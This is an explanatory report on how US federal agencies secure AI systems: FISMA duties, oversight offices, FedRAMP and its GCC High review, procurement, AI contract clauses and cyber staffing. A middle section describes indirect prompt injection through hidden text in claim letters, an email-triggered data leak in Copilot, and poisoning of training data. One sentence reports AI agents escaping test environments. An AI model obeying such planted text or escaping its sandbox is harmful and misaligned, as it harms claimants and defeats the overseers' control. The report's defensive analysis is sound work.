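# How the US government secures its AI systems, and how far it relies on Palantir and other contractors

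## Who is responsible for securing the federal government's AI and computer systems?

Each US federal agency is responsible for securing its own computer systems. A few central offices write rules and check the agencies' work, and private companies supply much of the technology. The government depends on thousands of these systems. Some are used to pay pensions and others to help officers choose military targets, and a growing number contain artificial intelligence (AI). For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested a record $75.7 billion for civilian agencies' information technology, $7.7 billion above their expected 2026 spending, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026). That figure excludes military technology.

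Securing the government's own systems, buying technology and overseeing frontier AI companies are three separate jobs, though public debate tends to conflate them. Securing systems means keeping them running and keeping intruders out. Buying well means getting technology that works, at a fair price, on terms that will still suit the agency in five years. Overseeing frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models, means judging whether a model endangers anyone, including people who never deal with the government. An agency can do one of these jobs properly and fail at another. It might secure a system for which it paid twice the going rate, or get an excellent price on a model that no government employee has ever tested. Different people are responsible for each job, and the law on securing and buying is much more extensive than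 the law on overseeing.

### The agency head's duty

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for securing the systems the agency uses. The Treasury secretary is responsible for Treasury's systems, and the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the EPA's. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that would follow if someone read, altered, destroyed or cut off access to the information without permission. Someone at the agency therefore has to judge how much protection each system needs. A page of park opening hours, for example, needs less than a file of tax returns.

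The duty also covers information that others hold on the agency's behalf and systems that a contractor runs for it. An agency that moves its case files onto a company's servers is still responsible for securing them. The section has no separate rule for AI, so the same duty applies to a chatbot that handles benefit claims as to any other information system.

In practice, the agency head gives the chief information officer (CIO) the authority to make the agency comply. The CIO must appoint a senior security officer who has professional qualifications, security as a primary duty and an office with resources. The agency must test the controls on every system in its inventory at least once a year and maintain a process for fixing the problems the tests find. It must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has happened. FISMA also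 requires the agency head to employ enough trained people to do this work. Under government-wide policy, an agency official must sign an authorization to operate before a system goes live, accepting the risk that remains.

### The offices that set rules, give orders and check

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, oversees agencies' security policies and practices. The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* gives this authority to OMB's director, now Russell Vought, who exercises it mostly through memoranda. OMB's published list includes one from January 2026 on a "risk-based approach" to software and hardware security, and one from December 2025 on "unbiased AI principles".

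The federal chief information officer works inside OMB and leads on technology across the agencies. Greg Barbaccia held the post until the end of August 2026, when he returned to Palantir, whose data software now runs central military and civilian functions. Citing unnamed sources, Will and Alder (2026) reported in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* that the EPA's CIO would succeed him. OMB did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

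A separate White House official, the national cyber director, coordinates cybersecurity strategy across the government. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Sean Cairncross no longer held the post and that the president intended to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, was filling in.

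The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles the operational work for civilian networks. FISMA lets the secretary of homeland security issue directives that agency heads must obey, and CISA prepares and enforces them. The department used this power in 2017 to make agencies remove the antivirus products of Kaspersky, a Russian company. According to SecurityWeek, a more recent order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, makes federal organizations rank software flaws by real-world risk. CISA also runs the federal incident center, which under the U.S. Code gives agencies threat intelligence and consults other offices about incidents.

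CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*. Nick Andersen is the acting director. At his Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio gave only high-level answers about how he would restore the agency after two years of cuts, wrote Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. The nomination has opponents in both parties, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Sabin that LoSapio was "completely lacking in the independence and objectivity" the job needs. A CISA spokesperson defended his technical expertise and experience. Independence matters because CISA's orders bind agencies that run Palantir's software, so as director LoSapio may have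 to tell them to fix or disconnect his former employer's product.

CISA's orders do not apply to national security systems. FISMA defines these as systems used for any of the following: intelligence work, command of military forces, weapons, other functions critical to military or intelligence missions, or handling classified information. The "critical to missions" category excludes routine administration, so an ordinary Army payroll system does not qualify. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a national security system because it supports military targeting. The orders also exclude certain other systems that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies operate.

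The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-making agency, is the central office for securing national security systems. A 1990 presidential directive made its director the "national manager" for the security of these systems, and a 2022 memorandum gave the national manager power to issue binding directives. The NSA sets requirements and provides help, but the U.S. Code's *National security systems* leaves each agency head responsible for the systems that the agency operates or controls.

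The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory under Arvind Raman, writes the technical standards that most of this work is based on, including the long catalogue of security controls from which civilian agencies choose. NIST does not carry out inspections, so it is auditors who find out when an agency has applied a standard badly.

Two sets of auditors check the agencies' security. Inspectors general work inside the agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress. The U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation* (2023) requires an outside review of every agency's security program each year. Where an agency has an inspector general, that office does the review or picks an independent auditor to do it. The review includes testing a representative sample of systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress, under a comptroller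 general whose fifteen-year term outlasts any president's. It can examine the offices that write the rules as well as the agencies. For example, MeriTalk reported that GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance on speeding up the use of AI fell short on key privacy risks. Auditors can recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to switch a system off.

### Who does the buying

The General Services Administration (GSA), led by Administrator Edward Forst, negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, so that each doesn't have to start from scratch. GSA says it oversees more than $116 billion in products and services through federal contracts (*Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*). It also houses FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. FedRAMP's leadership also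 changed in 2026, and in August GSA was planning to reinstate the program's director, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*.

Most of the money still moves through individual agencies, where the key figure is the contracting officer. With narrow exceptions, only a contracting officer can commit the United States to a contract. Even a cabinet secretary's agreement with a chief executive is not binding until a contracting officer acts on it. Each officer holds a written warrant that sets the largest award he or she may sign. Within that limit, the officer decides how to run the competition or justifies a sole-source award (one that goes to a single company without competition), determines that the price is fair and reasonable, signs the contract, and later changes or ends it.

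Contracting officers train in procurement law and business, and few of them are engineers. Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant for its claims staff. The program office describes what the tool must do. Security staff list the protections it needs, technical evaluators score the offers, and once the work starts a contracting officer's representative watches the company's performance, without authority to alter the terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main buying rulebook, has long told contracting officers to seek advice from specialists, information security among them. (OMB announced the formal publication of an overhaul of that rulebook in June 2026.)

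The arrangement works when the specialists know what to ask for. If none of them points out that the agency will one day need its data back in a usable format, the officer has no reason to write a clause about it. The agency discovers the omission years later, when it tries to leave the vendor and finds that leaving costs too much, a problem known as vendor lock-in.

The law also forbids large civilian agencies from entering into any technology contract that the agency's CIO has not reviewed and approved. Vought (2026) repeated this rule to agency heads in March in *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*. He told those CIOs to send OMB a monthly list of the contracts they personally approve and any contracts for digital services to the public that their delegates approve. The lists were due from May to October 2026 unless OMB extended the period, and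 the Pentagon and national security systems were exempt.

He also told agencies to ask their vendors how much of each product the agency uses and what it pays, and to share the answers with OMB and GSA on request. He explained that contractors may hold information the government needs for its own buying decisions.

### Who oversees the frontier AI companies

No office is responsible for AI security in the way that an agency head is responsible for information security under FISMA. The closest to a technical overseer is a small center within NIST that tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the new name matches an executive order of 29 September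 directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. This reads more like an offer to help companies than a description of a regulator, and CAISSI does not license models.

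The AI testing agency's place in the government is also unsettled. Director Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's Raman became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press found that agency officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A tester that answers to political staff may get quicker decisions, but it is harder for outsiders to trust its favorable test results.

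Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, in the autumn of 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Clayton is one of its four leaders. Another is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, who has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The FTC can enforce the law, whereas the safety accord that several companies signed with Trump is one page long and carries no penalties.

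Clayton's several posts give him part of the responsibility for both securing government systems and overseeing AI companies. A former CISA official told Sabin that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton plans to stay only until the Senate confirms Davies, and that Clayton's other work overlaps with cybersecurity anyway.

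### What a government AI system consists of

"The government's AI" usually means several products from several suppliers, stacked on one another.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Provides servers, storage and networks | Private companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; some agencies keep their own data centers |
| Data platform | Joins records from separate databases and controls who may see them | Often private software, including Palantir's; the records belong to the agency |
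| Model | Turns a question and supporting material into text, a score or a prediction | Private companies for frontier models; agencies build some smaller models themselves |
| Application | Gives the user a screen and a sequence of steps | A commercial product, a contractor's custom work or the agency's own code |
| Operating staff | Set permissions, install fixes, watch for trouble | A mixture of government employees and contractors' staff |

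In the claims assistant example, a caseworker types a question about a disability claim into the application. The data platform checks which records that caseworker may see and fetches them. The application passes the question and the records to the model, which runs on rented servers and returns a draft answer. The caseworker reads the draft and decides what to do with it.

A mistake in any layer can undo good work in the others. If the data platform's permissions are too loose, the assistant will show a caseworker files that he or she has no right to read, even if the cloud is well defended and the model works as intended. Private companies almost always supply the cloud and the frontier model, and often the data platform, and the agency can see into each only as far as its contract and its own staff's skill allow. The agency head is still responsible for securing all of them.

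### Work that only government employees may do

Federal law limits how much of this work an agency can hand over to contractors. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Setting agency policy, commanding troops and awarding contracts qualify, but writing software, running a server and testing a network for weaknesses do not.

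The harder cases depend on how much discretion the work involves. Under a 2011 policy letter from OMB's procurement office, a function is inherently governmental if the person doing it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, and existing policy or an official's supervision does not already limit the choice. So a contractor may collect and analyze evidence about a system's security and recommend approval, but only a government employee may accept the risk. Likewise, a contractor may help compare bids but may not choose the winner.

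An official who lacks the knowledge to question a contractor's recommendation can approve it and satisfy the definition, even though the contractor has in effect made the decision. To address that risk, the 2011 letter told agencies to watch contractors more closely when their work, such as drafting policy or evaluating another contractor, comes close to an inherently governmental function. It also added a category of "critical functions", which contractors may lawfully perform but which require the agency to have enough capable employees of its own to keep control of its mission.

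## How does an agency secure an AI system it uses?

Most of an agency's security work is preparing for a system's authorization to operate and then making sure that the decision remains justified. The steps come from NIST's Risk Management Framework and are the same for an AI system as for a payroll database. The agency defines the system's boundary, rates the harm a failure could cause, chooses and installs controls, has someone independent test them, grants or refuses the authorization, and then monitors the system.

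In an invented example, a benefits agency turns the claims assistant described earlier, which only answered caseworkers' questions, into an agent. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and uses software tools to carry it out. When a disability claim arrives, the agent reads the forms, medical reports and letters in the case file and looks up the claimant's earnings. It writes to the claimant if something is missing and drafts a decision for a caseworker to approve. A contractor built the application. The model comes from a frontier AI company and runs on a commercial cloud.

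### From boundary to signature

The agency first decides what falls within the system's boundary. Here that includes the application, the code that connects the model to its tools, the searchable copy of the case files, the accounts the agent uses and the logs. The rented model and its servers are an outside service that the system depends on. The earnings database is also outside because it has its own owner and authorization. The agency records which data crosses the boundary and what protects it. If a developer adds an email tool the week before launch and nobody puts it on the boundary diagram, it won't be tested.

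Next the agency rates the harm that would follow if someone read the information without permission, if someone altered it, or if the system went down. Federal standards define three levels: low for a limited effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. Claim files contain diagnoses and Social Security numbers, and an altered draft could cost someone their income, so the agency would probably rate the first two harms as moderate. It might rate an outage as low, because caseworkers could read the files themselves. The system as a whole takes the highest of the three ratings, so it would be moderate.

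That rating determines the starting list of controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as giving each account only the access it needs or recording who opened which file. NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53, has more than a thousand controls. The starting list includes about 150 of them for a low-rated system and about 370 for a high-rated one. The agency then tailors the list by dropping controls that don't apply and adding others to address its particular risks.

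An agency shares the work of securing a cloud-hosted AI system with the cloud company. The company guards the data center, and the agency decides which caseworkers get accounts. Some controls need both of them. For instance, the company may supply encryption, but the agency has to turn it on and manage the keys. Each side can easily assume that the other has handled a shared control.

An assessor who did not build the system then checks whether the controls work by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. To check the agent's access, the assessor might read its list of permissions, ask who approved them, and log in as the agent to try to open a file the agent does not need. The agency lists the weaknesses the assessor finds and sets dates for fixing them.

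All of this goes to the authorizing official, who can sign, refuse or sign with conditions, for example by limiting the agent to fifty caseworkers for three months. A signature means that a named person knew about the remaining risk and considered the system worth it, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is secure.

After launch, staff scan for new flaws, review the logs and run the yearly tests that FISMA requires. The system should go back to the authorizing official after a significant change. This rule is harder to apply to AI because a supplier can replace a model without any action by the agency, and the new version may behave differently from the one the assessor tested.

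### Reusing another agency's review

FedRAMP, which the Obama administration created in 2011, spares agencies from repeating the cloud part of this work. A cloud company hires an approved assessment firm, FedRAMP reviews the resulting package, and the service appears in an online marketplace. The benefits agency could get the cloud company's evidence there and focus its own work on the agent.

The agency would still have to sign its own authorization to operate. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people in and out of government believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" meant the risk had been accepted for every agency at once. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to prevent that confusion.

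An agency that reuses a review inherits its gaps. The best-documented example is Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of email, document and meeting software for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to reconstruct how GCC High was approved.

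The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an assessment firm and the department's own staff had examined it, and soon deployed it department-wide. FedRAMP's reviewers began their work that April. They asked Microsoft for diagrams, at first only for the email service, showing where data travels between servers and where encryption protects it. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. One former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had paid to assess the product, privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information to assess it properly.

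In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP told Microsoft it would have to start over. Microsoft and the Justice Department's chief information officer objected. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for flaws and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

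Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had fixed the problems found where possible and had never received the 2024 team's criticism. It also says it has met the conditions of the approval. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

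The missing standard may explain some of the delay, but not why a second team, which had put the diagrams aside, reached the same conclusion as the first. Bergin himself called that team's findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. FedRAMP approved GCC High without being able to tell whether it was secure, though none of this proves that it is insecure. Justice officials later learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used China-based engineers to service the product. Agencies could deploy it during the review, so each year of delay made a refusal more expensive for the government and weakened FedRAMP's only real threat.

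GSA says that FedRAMP has since made significant reforms. GSA has also narrowed the program's role. A 2024 White House memorandum called for an expert program that could validate companies' claims, whereas GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, so it may be unable to do more. But an agency without its own specialists must then rely almost entirely on the company's claims and an assessment the company paid for.

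### What the faster route changed

FedRAMP announced a new route, 20x, in the spring of 2025. On the older route, Rev5, a company describes in prose how it meets each control. On 20x, it has to demonstrate measurable outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, using software that checks them repeatedly as far as possible. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* tells companies to list the resources they will check for each indicator, the automated and manual checks, and how often each check runs. For example, a company might run a program every day that lists all administrators and flags any without a strong login. Companies on 20x also no longer need an agency to sponsor their application.

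Demand exceeded FedRAMP's capacity from the start. The first pilot, in 2025, drew 26 complete submissions, but staff finished reviewing only 13, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second pilot tested the method on moderate-level services and prioritized AI products. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

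That uncertainty matters because an automated check covers only what its author thought to include. A program can confirm every day that 400 listed servers encrypt their traffic and still miss one that was left off the list. The new rules also leave agencies to make more of the judgments about encryption, the subject on which the GCC High review stalled. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. Companies document where they use it, and each agency decides whether that is enough. Still, a daily check has an advantage over a written plan because it can catch a setting that changed overnight.

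The 2026 rules also replaced the low, moderate and high levels with four classes. Class A is for newcomers, and B, C and D roughly match the old levels. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first company to earn Class C certification under the complete new rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B one. Nearly 100 other products, including some of Anthropic's, had started the process. No product had a 20x Class D certification, which FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot late in the year.

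FedRAMP said agencies already used the pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacked the data to show this. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, so companies have little choice but to move to 20x.

The benefits agency would probably look for a Class C service to run its model. The certification would give the agency evidence on whether the supplier encrypts data, fixes flaws and controls its administrators' access. It would provide little evidence on how the model behaves when a claimant's letter contains instructions meant for the model.

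### What AI adds to the risk

Conventional software usually keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so a database can store a letter that reads "delete all records" without deleting anything. A language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text and can't reliably separate the two. Someone could therefore add a line to a claim, in tiny white text, that instructs any AI reading it to treat the medical evidence as complete. The caseworker could then receive a draft that favors the claimant without ever seeing the hidden line. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

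Malicious instructions in a message can also make an AI system expose data. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single email make it send out information from a user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but filters against such messages mainly recognize the wordings their designers expected, and an attacker can keep rewording. It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person and to limit what it can do when that happens.

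Poisoning data is a slower attack. If the agency trains the model further on past decisions, anyone who can alter those records can bias the model. Changing one paragraph of the policy manual that the agent consults may be even easier, and every later draft would then repeat the error. An employee or contractor with ordinary editing rights could do either without breaking in.

Records can leak without an attacker, through loose permissions or through stored copies. The supplier may keep the text it receives, or the agency's own logs may hold copies of medical reports with weaker protection than the case files have.

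These problems get worse when the agent has more permissions than it needs. A developer in a hurry may give it an administrator's account so that everything works the first time. A hidden instruction can spoil one draft if the agent can read one case and write a draft, but it could redirect payments if the agent can change bank details. Permissions are also a common concern in government software without agents. A 2025 Army memo warned that the Army could not control who saw what in a prototype battlefield network that Palantir helped build.

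For the benefits agent, the main protections could look like this:

| Threat | Control | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| A letter contains hidden instructions | Remove invisible text before the model reads the letter; require a caseworker's consent before the agent sends anything out | The assessor plants test letters before launch; security staff repeat the test whenever the model changes |
| Someone alters the manual or the past decisions used for training | Limit who can edit them, record every change and rerun old claims whose correct outcome is known | The office that owns the data reviews changes; the assessor samples the records |
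| Claimants' records reach the wrong person | Give the agent only the access rights of the caseworker it is helping; forbid the supplier to train on the data | The assessor tests the access rights; the contracting officer's representative asks the supplier for evidence |
| The agent has too many permissions | Open one case at a time, close access when the case ends, allow no changes to payments and log every action | The system's owner reviews the permissions; the inspector general can test a sample |

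Most of these controls, including limited access, change records and logging, are already in the catalog and are now being applied to a new kind of user, the AI system. Tests with planted letters and reruns of old claims take more design work, because someone has to decide how many letters to try and how many failures to tolerate.

### The rules written for AI

NIST is developing "overlays" that adapt the SP 800-53 catalog to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. Since then, the project page has shown only a change of name in October 2026 and no full public draft. The benefits agency would have to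 choose its own controls for an agent, and its assessor would have no finished NIST list to check them against.

A broader companion document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop the following month. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the overlays should supply the implementation detail. The profile can help a chief information officer set priorities, but it would not specify which permissions the agent's developer should remove.

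OMB's memoranda already bind agencies, though they deal more with how officials use and buy AI than with how engineers secure it. Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The benefits agent would almost certainly qualify, so the agency would have to test it before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train the people who use it, keep a human in oversight and give claimants a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

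Its companion, M-25-22, covers purchases. It directs agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and to negotiate terms that let the agency move its data elsewhere. A third memorandum, from December 2025, implements a presidential order against "ideological biases" in the models that agencies buy. It requires suppliers to document how their models comply.

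GSA turned parts of this policy into contract language. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. It would have let the government use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose and banned foreign AI systems. After industry protested, GSA published a narrower proposal in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June text applied only where a large language model processes government data, and exempted models inside common products such as word processors. It prohibited training on that data and asked contractors to maximize their use of American models, but not to guarantee it.

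The June text also divided responsibility among four roles: developing the model, hosting it, adapting it to a task and delivering the finished product. The main contractor had to pass the relevant duties down to the company in each role. In the example, the frontier AI company is the developer, the cloud company is the host, and the contractor that built the application has the other two roles. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) pointed out that the duties would reach companies that may have no part in the main contract. No company had to disclose source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). This protects the companies' business but leaves an assessor to judge the model mostly from the outside.

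GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main objections. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that the clause would exclude openly published models, because a publisher with no connection to the government can't accept its duties. A contractors' coalition said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial supplier's staff from reviewing content. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to impose it across the government.

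Palantir has a point about the model itself, since a platform company can't retrain another company's product. But Palantir controls which records its platform passes to the model, which tools the model can use and what gets logged. Most of the benefits agent's protections depend on those controls. If no company accepts responsibility for a model's behavior, the agency head remains responsible, despite having even less influence over the model than the contractor has.

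GSA issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for the formal rulemaking to finish (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

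### Keeping a system secure after approval

An authorization to operate can go out of date overnight, when someone discovers a flaw in software the system uses. CISA shortened the time for fixing the most dangerous flaws with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions an agency has to ask:

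- Can outsiders reach the affected system from a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of those that attackers already exploit?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines run from three to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade. A flaw with three or more of the risky attributes needs a fix within three days, said Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' flaws fall into that group and that more than 60% can wait for an upgrade. In some urgent cases the agency must also look for signs of a break-in, because fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

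Butera said agencies need to act quickly partly because attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short ones. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

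The directive does not bind contractors directly, so agencies have to review their contracts and add the duty where it is missing. The duty applies to cloud companies through FedRAMP. FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most Rev5 services rely on "insufficient" and brought its new patching rules forward by about six months, to the same date, 7 December. Companies that need more time can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

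In the benefits example, the agency would probably have to fix a widely exploited flaw in the agent's public claims portal within three days. The deadlines help much less against hidden instructions, because a model's general tendency to follow such instructions usually has no entry in CISA's catalog, and no update removes it completely.

Butera expects agencies to manage the three-day deadline despite their recent staff cuts, but their audit record gives some reason for doubt. Inspectors general rate agencies' security programs each year using a shared set of questions, the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. A program normally has to reach the fourth of five levels to count as effective. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reports that 18 of 23 large agencies fell short in 2021 and 15 in 2022.

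Later results for individual agencies are mixed at best. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the standard in nine of ten areas in fiscal 2025 but earned the top rating for responding to incidents. Its inspector general found that the agency had written policies but did not apply them consistently. Such an agency could produce complete documentation for an AI agent even if the documented controls work only some of the time.

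The Department of Veterans Affairs also did badly for fiscal 2025, but it objected that the audit did "not fully reflect the current state" of its program, according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, but Agency Disagrees*. The report came out on 27 July 2026, almost ten months after the fiscal year ended, which lends the objection some support. The ratings also measure how well an agency manages security rather than how often intruders get in. Agencies and inspectors general have told GAO that some of the questions are not useful.

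## Does the government have enough skilled staff?

The government doesn't know how many people it has with the skills to plant test letters, question a cloud company's encryption diagrams or fix a flaw within three days. The most thorough count dates from April 2024, before the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce, and the auditors who compiled it called it incomplete and unreliable. Better figures exist for CISA, which lost about a third of its employees in 18 months.

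### Counting the cyber workforce

GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) surveyed 23 large civilian agencies on the size and cost of their information technology and cybersecurity workforce. The agencies reported at least 63,934 employees, with salaries of about $9.4 billion a year, and at least 4,151 contractor staff, at a cost of $5.2 billion. The count includes people who manage IT projects as well as people who hunt for intruders, but it leaves out the Department of Defense and intelligence staff.

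The contractor figures can't be right. Dividing cost by people gives about $147,000 for each employee and nearly $1.3 million for each contractor, a gap that inspired The Stack's headline *Federal cyber contracters may be earning 9x permanent salaries*. More likely, agencies knew roughly what they had spent but not how many people they had paid for. Of the 23 agencies, only the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) believed its contractor data was complete, and eight had no contractor data at all. The Energy Department told GAO that a manual count would not yield valuable information.

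Even the spending figure is probably far too low. Agencies reported $23.9 billion more in contractor labor costs for fiscal 2024 on the government's public IT spending website than they reported to GAO. If the website is more accurate, agencies spend more than twice as much on contractors' labor as on their own cyber employees' salaries.

The count of cyber employees also has problems. The Department of Health and Human Services had no documents to support 79% of the staff it reported. The Agriculture Department reported 89% fewer cyber employees than OPM had on record for it. Agencies also use different thresholds for whom to count. The EPA includes anyone who spends at least 10% of their time on cyber work, while the State Department sets the threshold at 25%. Seventeen agencies had no defined threshold.

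GAO attributed part of the problem to the national cyber director's office, which had not told agencies how to improve their data. In February 2025 the office suspended meetings of a group that coordinated agencies' work on the subject while it waited for a new director. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's four recommendations.

An accurate count of staff would show whether the government has enough people only if each agency also worked out how many it needs. GAO examined that kind of planning at five departments, including Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and reported in January 2025 that most had not fully adopted the recommended practices. By June, none had carried out GAO's recommendations.

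### How far CISA shrank

CISA's size is easier to establish because OPM publishes how many people are on its payroll. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) combines those records with budget documents:

| | Before the cuts | Latest | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on board | 3,395 (September 2024) | 2,285 (March 2026) | Not applicable |
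| Funded positions | 3,732 (fiscal 2025) | Not yet available | 2,865 |
| Annual budget | $2.87 billion (fiscal 2025) | $2.61 billion (fiscal 2026) | $2.49 billion |

CISA's official headcount fell only after staff had begun leaving. It was still 3,178 in September 2025, although a CISA employee had estimated by June that about 1,000 people had resigned or gone on administrative leave, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). These figures can both be right because people on paid leave remain on the payroll, and many federal employees who accepted the administration's resignation offer stayed on it until the end of that September. A record shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may have led others to leave. It lasted from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce,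 Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

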